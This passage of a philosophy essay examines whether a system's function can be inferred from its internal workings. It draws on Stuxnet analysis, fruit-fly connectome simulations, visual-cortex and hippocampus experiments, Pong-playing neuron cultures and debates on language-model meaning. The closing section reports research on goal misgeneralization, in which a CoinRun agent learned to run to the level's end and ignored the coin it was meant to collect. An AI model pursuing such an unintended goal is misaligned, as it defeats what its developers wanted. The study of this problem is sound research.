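The number of examples helps rule out some uses. The makers consistently gave the object twelve faces, knobs and unequal holes, but they varied its overall size and the diameters of the holes. If it had been a gauge for coins or pipes of a standard size, we would expect the same diameters to recur. The examples therefore show which features mattered to the makers, but not why.

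### Stuxnet

Computer-security analysts had the code of Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in June 2010, and could work out which instructions led to which. They soon learned that it searched for a particular type of Siemens industrial controller, but such controllers run many kinds of machinery, and early reports suggested that its purpose was to steal industrial secrets. In September the German control-systems expert Ralph Langner argued that it was a weapon for sabotage. He guessed that the target was Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, partly because so many infected computers were in Iran.

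The analysts identified the more likely target, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, by comparing numbers in the code with facts from elsewhere:

| In the code | Known from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| two identification numbers for equipment | an industry register assigned them to frequency converters from a Finnish and an Iranian company |
| converters running at 807 to 1,210 hertz | the United States restricts exports of converters that exceed 600 hertz, because they can be used to enrich uranium |
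| a frequency of 1,064 hertz | the nominal frequency of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge |
| six groups of 164 | inspectors had reported that Natanz arranged its centrifuges in groups of 164 |

A frequency converter controls the speed of an electric motor. Engineers at the security company Symantec couldn't interpret the two identification numbers until a Dutch specialist in industrial networks gave them a tip. In November 2010 the engineers published the range of frequencies, but added that they weren't experts and didn't know every machine that ran so fast. A month later the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington that studies nuclear programmes, pointed out the match with the IR-1 centrifuge. An official had told the institute the centrifuge's frequency in 2008.

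Each match alone left other possibilities open, since some machine tools also run at very high speeds and many things could come in groups of 164. But it is very unlikely that another plant in Iran both ran its motors at 1,064 hertz and arranged its machines in groups of 164. Journalists later supported the analysts' conclusion, reporting that the United States and Israel had directed the program at Iran's enrichment plant. Neither government has officially acknowledged doing so.

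Someone with only Stuxnet's code could have discovered that 1,064 hertz was important to the program, but not that it was the operating frequency of a centrifuge. The inspectors' reports were as necessary as the code for working out what the code was for. When Langner wrongly named the Bushehr nuclear plant as the target, he already had the code but lacked the outside information he needed to identify the right site.

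### What made the inferences succeed

Stuxnet's analysts and the researchers who studied the Antikythera mechanism both succeeded by finding numbers that were unlikely to occur by chance and that matched something they knew about independently. Several such matches together can leave only one plausible answer, much as a coded message longer than its unicity distance usually has only one solution. The games dial's division into quarters was too common to reveal its purpose in this way, and so are the features of a dodecahedron.

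The matching part of the world must also still exist, or somebody must have recorded it. The Moon still follows the cycles that the Greek maker built into the gears, so astronomers could have worked out the number 235 even if every ancient text had disappeared. If the dodecahedron belonged to a Roman game or ceremony that nobody wrote down, archaeologists may have nothing left to match it with. Nobody worked from internal operation alone in either successful case, so these cases don't refute Harman's claim that nobody could infer a function that way.

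Two successes in three cases don't show that investigators usually succeed, because all three cases are famous, two for having a convincing answer and the third for still lacking one. Museums own many obscure objects of unknown use that scholars have never written about. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of unidentified objects and programs before anyone knew which could be solved, and then count the failures. They would also need an independent way to check the answers, which is rarely available for an object made two thousand years ago. Even then, the rate would depend on the sample, because a program full of exact settings gives investigators many more numbers to match than a bronze ornament does.

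## Evidence from brains

Nobody designed the fruit fly, so biologists have no design notes on what its neurons are for. They do have an almost complete map of its brain's wiring, called a *connectome*. To make it, researchers photographed thin slices of a fly's brain with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from slice to slice. The map shows which neurons connect with each other and by how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects the next.

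A connectome omits parts of a brain's internal operation, including how readily each neuron fires and how hunger and hormones change its responses. If researchers can't work out what a circuit does from its connectome, the missing information may therefore be elsewhere inside the animal rather than in its surroundings.

### Wiring plus an assumed task

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) models the part of the fly's visual system that handles motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as they are in the fly. Using the connectome and assuming that neurons of one type behave alike left 734 numbers to estimate, such as how quickly each type reacts and how strong a single synapse is. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million connection strengths to estimate.

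To find these numbers, the researchers assumed that the circuit's function was to detect motion. They fed film clips to the model's light-sensitive cells and adjusted the numbers until a second network, the decoder, could compute from the model's activity how the picture was moving. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, so it couldn't compare moments to detect motion, and the model of the fly's neurons had to do this instead.

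Lappalainen and colleagues produced 50 such models without recordings from living flies, then compared them with 26 earlier studies that did have recordings. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 types of neuron, and the models, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also correctly identified two families of neurons, T4 and T5, as the ones that respond to motion in a particular direction.

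The researchers then left out parts of the information:

| What the model had | Preference for brighter or darker | Response to direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained to detect motion | accurate | accurate |
| Full wiring, random values instead of training | accurate | poor |
| Only which types of neuron connect, trained to detect motion | poor | poor |
| Which individual neurons connect, and whether they excite or inhibit, but not how strongly; trained to detect motion | accurate | showed which neurons prefer a direction, but not which direction |

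The second row shows that the wiring was informative even without a task, but the researchers needed both the wiring and the task to predict how neurons respond to direction. This supports Harman's understanding claim, since adding what the circuit was for improved the account of the neurons. It is much weaker evidence about the inference claim, because the researchers assumed, rather than found, that the circuit detects motion.

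Researchers could test the inference claim by training the same wiring on several rival tasks and seeing which task produced the most lifelike neurons. There is some reason to think this would work, because among the 50 models, those that were better at detecting motion also tended to have more realistic T4 and T5 neurons. But researchers would have to think of the rival tasks, and they would need recordings from living flies to judge which neurons were lifelike.

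Egan could reply, as she does about Marr's filter, that the network would do the same calculation whatever its inputs represented. That is fair, but biologists chose this calculation because flies need to see where they are going.

The wiring and the task together did not fully determine how individual neurons behaved in the models. In the fly, a type of neuron called T4c responds most strongly to upward motion. T4c did the same in some of the 50 models, responded most strongly to downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in a third group. The three groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the circuit performed almost equally well in all of them. A difference in a neuron's activity therefore doesn't always change what the whole circuit can do.

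Two types of neuron that feed into T4c swapped their preferences for light and dark between the upward and downward models. If an experimenter records from T4c in a fly and finds that it prefers upward motion, she can discard the other models and so learn about the two input types as well. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports from theoretical work that one wiring diagram usually permits many patterns of activity, and that recordings from a small subset of neurons can settle which is right. Such recordings are also evidence from inside the animal, so this kind of ambiguity does not support Harman.

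Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when the method should work, using artificial networks that read handwritten digits. They treated each network as an unknown brain, copied which neurons were connected, and retrained everything else. When only 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the copy's neurons matched the original's well, with a median correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38, because a densely connected network has many more ways to do the same task. Real brains are sparsely connected, which makes them easier cases for the method.

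### A whole brain with labelled ends

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain without training the model on a task. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires if its charge reaches a threshold. The model takes the number of synapses between neurons from the connectome, and uses each neuron's predicted transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. The only free parameter is the strength per synapse.

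The researchers relied on knowing what the neurons at each end of the circuit do, rather than on a task. They activated the neurons that detect sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis so the fly can eat. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 did. Of all 164 predictions they could test, 91 per cent were right. That figure overstates the model's accuracy a little, because most types in the light experiment do nothing to the proboscis, so "no effect" was usually a safe guess. Without that experiment, the figure was 84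 per cent.

Without the labels "sugar" and "proboscis", the simulation would be a far larger version of Harman's program of letters. The researchers used these labels, the wiring and the known function of MN9 to work out one effect of a group of taste neurons called Ir94e. Biologists had suggested that these neurons attract flies to mild salt. The simulation indicated that they would instead hold the proboscis back, and experiments on flies confirmed it. The researchers still didn't know exactly which substances activate these neurons in nature, or why a fly benefits from eating less when it meets those substances.

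Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, went further in inferring function from wiring. He used the connections in the fly's visual system to predict that six types of neuron belong to a circuit for seeing form and respond to the orientation of what is in front of the fly. If experiments confirm this, it will be good evidence against the strong claim that function cannot be inferred from internal operation. But Seung already knew that the system was visual, and he could draw on decades of research into how neurons in other animals respond to orientation, much as Lazebnik's engineer could recognise an amplifier.

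The mistakes in Shiu and colleagues' model came mostly from what the connectome omits. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed the role of a neuron called Phantom, which may make the fly eat by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. A second neuron seems to depend on a slow chemical signal that the model lacks. The review *Connectomes* describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics and in a single state, rather than a twin of the living brain.

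### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, but its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model. A few of its neurons control the fly's direction and speed through separate programs, which had already been trained to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The company calls the simulated visual system "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

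A fly that walks in such a simulation is poor evidence that its wiring explains walking. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington connected the brain of a nematode worm to the same kind of body. They trained an additional network to convert signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated animal walked. A nematode has no legs, so the additional network must have supplied much of the skill. A complicated alignment map can do the same when researchers match an untrained language model to an algorithm. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on Lappalainen and colleagues' model, told The Transmitter that a random network might also walk if someone connected it to a body as Eon did. Shiu, who now works at Eon, accepted that the simulation isn't a full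 copy of a fly.

The difficulty affects other work that trains a controller. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes a simulated fly whose network learned to walk and fly by imitating recordings of real flies. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the controller. In either case, a simulated fly that walks shows that the network could learn the skill, but determining what the fly's own wiring contributed requires a comparison with other wiring.

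In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made that comparison without any training. Their connectome has 172,433 neurons and covers both the brain and the nerve cord, which is roughly a fly's spinal cord. They kept Shiu and colleagues' values for every parameter and connected the network to a body with two fixed rules. One rule turns smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons. The other turns activity in the leg motor neurons into steps and uses certain brain neurons to adjust turning.

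Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas, where walls stood between them and 32 sources of odour:

| What controlled the body | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The measured wiring | 95% |
| The same neurons rewired, each with as many connections of each kind as before | 18% |
| The measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 11% |
| A random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
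| The fly's own leg commands, replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The rewired network is the control that critics said Eon's demonstration lacked, and its poor score is good evidence that the measured wiring matters. The replayed commands scored worst, so the fly's success depended on reacting to what it sensed after each movement. This feedback loop, like a thermostat's, runs partly outside the machine.

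The second rule also determines what some of the neurons appear to do. In a living fly, neurons called MDN cause backward walking. They activate leg neurons in the simulation too, but the rule turns all leg activity into forward steps, so nobody can tell from the simulation whether the fly would have backed away. Another neuron, DNa02, turns a living fly towards the neuron's own side. In the simulation, it increases the activity of the leg neurons on that side, and the rule turns the body the other way. The same signals can make a fly approach or retreat, depending on how the legs respond to them.

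This illustrates Harman's argument well if the boundary runs around the nervous system. If it runs around the whole fly, the muscles are inside, and an account of how they pull would establish which way the fly turns. Harman said there was no natural place to draw the line.

Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 nerve pathways without the body. Biologists already knew what each pathway does, and seven behaved as expected. The signal that makes a fly jump away from danger failed at its last step, where living flies have an electrical junction that the connectome doesn't record. The signal got through once the researchers added one. In the model, a single odour activated 68 per cent of a group of neurons in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in living flies. The researchers had to weaken one class of synapse before the model could properly associate a particular odour with something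 to avoid.

This evidence shows what the wiring can do, given what biologists had already learned from living flies about its inputs and outputs, but it doesn't show that the wiring's function is to find odours. Minnick and colleagues counted the odour sources the fly reached because they knew that flies use smell to find food.

### Stripes and landscapes

Experimenters can also change the surroundings of a living brain, rather than add surroundings to a simulated one. Physiologists have long tested neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) with gratings, which are patterns of regular stripes. In 2004 Stephen David, William Vinje and Jack Gallant compared how V1 neurons in awake macaques responded to rapid sequences of gratings and to images that changed as they would if the animal were looking around a natural scene.

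For each neuron, researchers fitted one mathematical model to its responses to gratings and another to its responses to natural images. The model fitted to natural images was, on average, more than twice as accurate at predicting the neuron's responses to new natural images. The models differed mainly in inhibition (signals that make a neuron less likely to fire), which natural images brought out in ways that gratings did not.

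A neuron can seem to have one function for stripes and another for landscapes while following the same rule for both. For example, its firing might depend on the light at the centre of its receptive field minus half the light around it. If an experimenter shows it small spots on a dark screen, the surrounding light is always zero, so the neuron seems to respond to the centre alone. In a landscape, the surrounding light varies and the subtraction becomes obvious. The first experiment sampled too few inputs to reveal the full rule, as happened with the BERT units that seemed to have different themes in different collections of text.

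In the 2005 article "In Praise of Artifice", Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon argued that natural scenes are bad tools for finding a theory of vision, though they agreed that the theory must eventually predict responses to them. Brightness, edges and texture vary together in a photograph, so it's hard to tell which of them made a neuron fire.

Research on V2, the area that receives much of V1's output, supports them. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* used computer-generated textures with many of the regularities of natural ones, and paired each with noise that had the same mixture of coarse and fine detail at each orientation but lacked the more complex regularities. V1 neurons fire about equally to both on average, while V2 neurons fire more to the textures. It would have been hard to separate the two kinds of structure using only photographs.

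Both sides agree that a theory of vision must explain natural seeing. They disagree about which images help scientists develop one. Scientists can use artificial images and still aim to explain natural seeing, just as engineers can test a car's brakes in a laboratory even though the car is meant for the road. Harman's argument is about what the theory must explain, so he can accept either side's choice of images.

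An animal's ordinary surroundings also shape its visual system. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reports that neurons in a cat's V1 respond with less noise and more precise timing to natural scenes that move as if the animal were shifting its gaze. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* (Pecka, Han and colleagues, 2014) found that V1 neurons need normal visual experience after the eyes first open to become sensitive to natural patterns that extend beyond their receptive fields. An investigator with only the adult neurons might therefore learn something about the world the animal grew up in, much as the gears of the Antikythera mechanism preserve facts about the Moon.

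### Rats in virtual rooms

Virtual reality changes an animal's surroundings more drastically. Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus are *place cells*, which fire when the rat is in one part of a room. In a study published in 2015, Zahra Aghajan and colleagues studied these cells in a virtual room. They held rats in place on a ball that turned as the rats walked, and moved images of a room around them to match. The rats could see distant landmarks but didn't feel themselves moving through space.

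The cells' firing depended much less on where the rat was in the virtual room, and was slightly related to how far it had walked. But the timing of the firing was largely normal. Most spikes still came in episodes of about two seconds, with the usual relation to the rhythm of the hippocampus. When the task led the rats to repeat the same routes, the cells became much more selective for position and distance. Aghajan and colleagues concluded that distant landmarks alone are not enough to make the firing rate depend strongly on the rat's position.

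The result doesn't hold in every virtual room. In *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2018), the mice could turn their heads from side to side. Their place cells were less precise and more dependent on direction than in a real arena, but still recognisable, and the cells that signal which way the head points were as precise as usual. *Gaze-informed, task-situated representation of space in primate hippocampus during virtual navigation* reports that about half the hippocampal cells in its monkeys were selective for place, although the animals had no sense of bodily movement to match what they saw. The missing sensations therefore can't fully explain the rat result, unless monkeys rely on them less than rats do.

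Virtual surroundings can also make one type of neuron look like another. *Grid cells*, in an area next to the hippocampus, fire when an animal reaches regularly spaced points that form a triangular pattern across an open floor. Casali, Shipley and colleagues (2019), in *Entorhinal Neurons Exhibit Cue Locking in Rodent VR*, ran mice along virtual tracks with landmarks at regular intervals and found cells that also fired at regular intervals. When they recorded the same cells in a real open space, many showed no triangular pattern. These cells had apparently been responding to the landmarks, and anyone who had studied them on the virtual track alone could have mislabelled them as grid cells.

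None of these recordings shows by itself that the hippocampus has stopped doing its job in virtual reality. To find out, an experimenter has to test what the animal can still do and whether it needs its hippocampus to do it. In *Hippocampus-Dependent Goal Localization by Head-Fixed Mice in Virtual Reality*, Sato, Kawano and colleagues (2017) trained mice to remember where a goal was on a virtual track. The mice needed the upper part of the hippocampus to learn and recall the location, so the hippocampus was still contributing to memory for places in virtual reality.

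The place cells of Sato and colleagues' mice may have been fairly normal, because the mice ran along a line and Aghajan and colleagues had found that cells become more selective when animals repeat a route. A later experiment from the laboratory that had studied the rats avoids this problem. Jason Moore and colleagues reported in 2021 that rats could learn to find a hidden reward in an open virtual room while their hippocampal cells signalled position only weakly. The cells responded mainly to the distance travelled since the start and the direction of the head, and their activity was related to how well the rats performed.

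On the causal-role account, these cells' function in this task was to help the rats find the reward by tracking distance and direction. On the selected-effect account, their function is whatever helped the rats' ancestors in real rooms, since those ancestors never encountered a virtual one. The cells were performing that function badly if it was to signal position, but well, by other means, if it was to help the animal find its way back to useful places. The recordings and the rats' success are the same in either case.

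### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues, mostly at the Australian company Cortical Labs, experimented on neurons that, unlike the rats, had no body or life outside the experiment. They grew the neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes, and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

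The experimenters decided what the signals to and from the neurons stood for. The location of the electrical pulses represented the ball's position in one dimension, and the pulse rate represented its distance from the paddle. Activity in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. The neurons received a short, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of irregular stimulation when it missed. Kagan and colleagues expected the neurons to improve at the game, based on a theory that nervous systems act to make their input more predictable.

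In 20-minute sessions, the cultures' rallies became longer on average after the first five minutes. Cultures that received no feedback about hits and misses did not improve in this way. The cultures still played poorly, but the comparison suggests that feedback changed how they responded.

Kagan and colleagues' title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023, Fuat Balcı and many other neuroscientists objected that the experiment didn't justify such language. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The claim is much less startling under that definition, but few readers would understand the word that way.

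A culture's activity can change without the culture gaining a new ability. In a later analysis of the Pong experiments, Forough Habibollahi and colleagues (2023) found that signals about the game moved the cultures towards a balanced state, in which activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads through the whole culture. Cultures closer to this state tended to play better. But the signals could also produce it without feedback about hits and misses, and cultures that got no such feedback didn't learn.

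*Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks* reports that, after repeated training, cultured neurons responded differently to different patterns of stimulation and fired in more frequent and more synchronised bursts. The spontaneous activity of an untrained group did not change significantly. The researchers attribute the cultures' ability to classify patterns to these bursts. However, the cultures do nothing with the classifications. A person or a program has to compare the responses to identify which pattern caused each one.

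Learning of this modest kind may not require neurons. In 2024 Vincent Strong and colleagues connected an electrically active gel to Pong, and the gel's play improved as charged particles moved around inside it. Past stimulation affected the gel's later responses, which the researchers describe as a form of memory. Longer rallies are therefore weak evidence that a culture of neurons is doing anything like what a brain does.

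The experimenters also chose to call the game Pong, and could relabel the ball and paddle as the temperature and vent of a simulated greenhouse. The culture's achievement would still be that, with feedback, it came to act in ways that reduced the irregular stimulation it received.

A culture on a chip is the nearest thing in a laboratory to the philosophers' brain in a vat, especially a brain that grew in the vat. Harman interprets the brain in the vat by picturing an ordinary person who receives the same signals, but the culture has no such ordinary counterpart, because Kagan and colleagues' pulses don't copy the signals that any animal receives from a ball. The culture's activity also affects what it receives next, which need not be true of a brain in a vat.

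The culture's normal context is therefore hard to identify. Its designers intended it to play Pong, but its cells come from lineages that natural selection preserved for controlling animals' bodies. It spends most of its life in an incubator without a game. Playing well does not help keep it alive, because the laboratory staff feed it whether or not it hits the ball.

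## Trained AI systems tested outside their usual setting

A trained language model's history is much better documented than that of a culture of neurons. Its developers know what text they trained it on, how they scored its answers and what they wanted it to do, and they can find out what people now use it for. Any of these facts could determine the model's normal context, but they don't always imply the same one.

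Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard the news. A language model that hasn't been retrained still says that the capital is Warsaw. This answer is wrong if the model's function is to state facts, but right if its function is to predict what people would write next, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

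Williams looks for the answer in the model's training. Developers first *pre-train* a model by hiding the next word of a passage, having the model predict it, and adjusting the model if the prediction is wrong. Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

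Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour. Pre-training favours a likely continuation even if it is false, so the false answer "Warsaw" is a success for a model that has had only pre-training. It could be an error after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge answers by what they mean and may reject one because it is false.

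However, a reviewer who hasn't heard about Kraków will also prefer "Warsaw", so RLHF rewards answers that reviewers believe as well as answers that are true. These are usually the same answers, just as small dark moving things were usually flies for the ancestors of Dennett's frog, so the training history fits both descriptions of the model's job. The model's present use might support a third description, predicting what people write, because a linguist could use it to study how people write and would want it to say "Warsaw" whatever its developers intended.

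### Whether a language model's words refer to things

A model's normal context may also determine what its words are about, or whether they are about anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. But it has never encountered a coconut, so its skill with the word wouldn't help it pick one out.

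Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that most of a word's meaning doesn't come from the things it refers to. We would recognise postage stamps made of clear glass, or a scent that ants used as a stamp, because of how the concept is connected with paying, letters and delivery. In their view, a model whose internal states are connected in similar ways has an important part of the concept. They think a model can learn these connections from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements.

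Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or training objective. They call this view conceptual role theory, as Harman calls his, but their version is much closer to Block's short-armed roles than to Harman's long-armed ones. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference has to connect language with perception and action, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference is part of the role of some concepts, so they disagree with Harman mainly about how far a concept can function without reference.

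Also, much of their evidence shows only that models place words with similar meanings close together, not that they draw inferences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise a more basic difficulty in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to explain why a particular network is about our world. This is the fixing claim applied to language models.

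Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that the history of the words could supply what is missing. In their example, Luke is taking a logic class and has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The claim is false, because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anybody. Luke knows hardly more about Peano than the ants do, but he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

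A language model gets its words from people, and those words have histories whether or not the model has access to them. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model has only the forms of words to work with. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) likewise holds that what a word refers to depends on a chain of communication outside the speaker, not on how a network processes the word.

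A version of the Twin Earth thought experiment shows more clearly how Mandelkern and Linzen differ from Piantadosi and Hill. Suppose that developers on both planets train a model only on texts from before 1750, and that these texts are identical. If they use the same program and the same random starting values, they will end up with identical networks. Piantadosi and Hill would have to say that the two models share whatever meaning comes from internal relations. If Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is right, "water" refers to H₂O in the Earth model's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's, even though the networks are identical.

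Both views could be correct about different parts of meaning, as Block's two-factor theory would suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a proposal by Ellie Pavlick to settle the question by examining models' internal representations. Such a study could show whether a model's states have a structure suited to referring. But if reference depends on history, no study of the network alone could show what its words refer to or distinguish the two planets.

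Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require something like an intention to use words as others do. Small children have such an intention without being able to explain it, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against setting a higher standard for machines. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only when produced with the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. On this view, even the word "and" has no literal meaning when a model produces it.

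Words can also get their meaning from earlier text, as Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). A photocopied page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier intends nothing. A simple program that copies long passages from its training text also produces meaningful words, because a causal chain connects each copy with an original. The case is less clear for a program that picks single words at random according to their frequency. A modern language model does neither, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of the original meaning survives in a new sentence. Intentions matter again if a model uses a new name for a new thing, because there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such cases could be explained if models had beliefs, desires and intentions.

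Researchers disagreed about this even before the current generation of models. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### How training could connect a model with the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a model's internal states as well as its words. They argue that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, and that selection or learning makes this possible by giving the state a function. On their view, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can give a language model's internal states such functions.

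They think adding pictures or a robot body to the training wouldn't be enough by itself. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and developers who use the recordings of millions of people to train a network to predict the next few seconds. This network would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be learning to continue a record that other people had produced. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a model trained only on text could be connected with the world in the relevant way, while one also trained on images might not be.

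Williams argues that to support such a claim, researchers would have to find that the network uses an internal pattern, and that the network's success depends on how well the pattern matches the thing it supposedly represents. A match alone isn't enough, because matches between patterns in a network and patterns in the world are easy to find. If neurons differed slightly in colour, somebody could probably match their shades to some feature of the surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.

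Jack Merullo and colleagues produced evidence about the first condition. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, it added a particular list of numbers to its internal state. The researchers then added the same list while the model was processing other countries. "China" tended to become "Beijing", and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only made the right city more likely. But the results showed that the model uses a relation between its internal states that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

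The second condition is harder to test. Researchers have also found that models arrange colour names roughly as people see the colours. Williams points out that the model may only be tracking how people use colour words, which resembles the arrangement of colours because those people can see them. To decide whether the arrangement represents colours or words, we need to know which of them the model's success depends on. We therefore have to look again at whether the training selected true answers or likely ones.

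### A coin at the end of the level

A much simpler system lets researchers separate two descriptions of a task that coincide during training. CoinRun is a video game in which a player starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI agent on 100,000 levels of the game for 200 million time steps (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

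Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned exactly the same rewards throughout training, so the rewards could not have favoured one goal over the other.

The agent sometimes picked up the coin anyway, because the coin was in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped. They suggest that the agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and didn't get stuck. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues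 scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues. They were also promoting their company's own remedy, but these figures are for the agent without it.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at getting it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get coins placed anywhere.

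"Go to the end" is itself ambiguous, because the agent's two parts had learned different things. The *actor*, which chose the moves, had learned to go right, while the *critic*, which estimated the reward still to come, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and adding a coin to the picture made no noticeable difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

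The agent's internal state can help to explain this behaviour. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their CoinRun agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues' agent may have responded to the coin a little, since it missed the coin slightly less often than a player that couldn't see it would have. In either case, an investigator who studied the network closely might have predicted that the agent would run past a moved coin, but only if she had thought of moving it. She couldn't have learned from the network that anyone would object to the agent missing the coin.

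### A function or a misfunction

Langosco and colleagues call getting the coin the *intended objective* and going right the *behavioural objective*. They also propose a way to tell an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has simply lost its way. It compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent took:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

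A device here is a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is immediately in front of the agent, and η is the probability assigned to each goal or device before seeing the path. If the total for goals is larger than the total for devices, the path looks more like the pursuit of some goal. An agent *misgeneralises* its goal if its path looks goal-directed in this sense but earns little of the intended reward.

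Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation on a grid of squares with a movable goal. It gave a path to the goal's new position and a path to its old position the same 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that mostly wandered at random scored 0.07. The calculation therefore separated purposeful from aimless movement very well, but it could not distinguish the path that succeeded from the one that went to the wrong place. To do that, the researchers had to use the intended reward, which they had chosen themselves. We would expect this from Harman's argument about misfunction.

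Bennett's and Wright's accounts of function differ on whether running past the coin is a misfunction. On Bennett's account, which is based only on a system's present laws, the agent's goal is to go right, and it succeeds. On Wright's formula, going right became established because it led to coins, so getting coins is its function and the agent has failed. Only the coin earned a reward, so if the experimenters had removed it from the training levels, the agent would have had no reward to learn from. This is a reply to a critic of Wright, who could object that the training strengthened movements to the right and that the coin never had to affect those movements.

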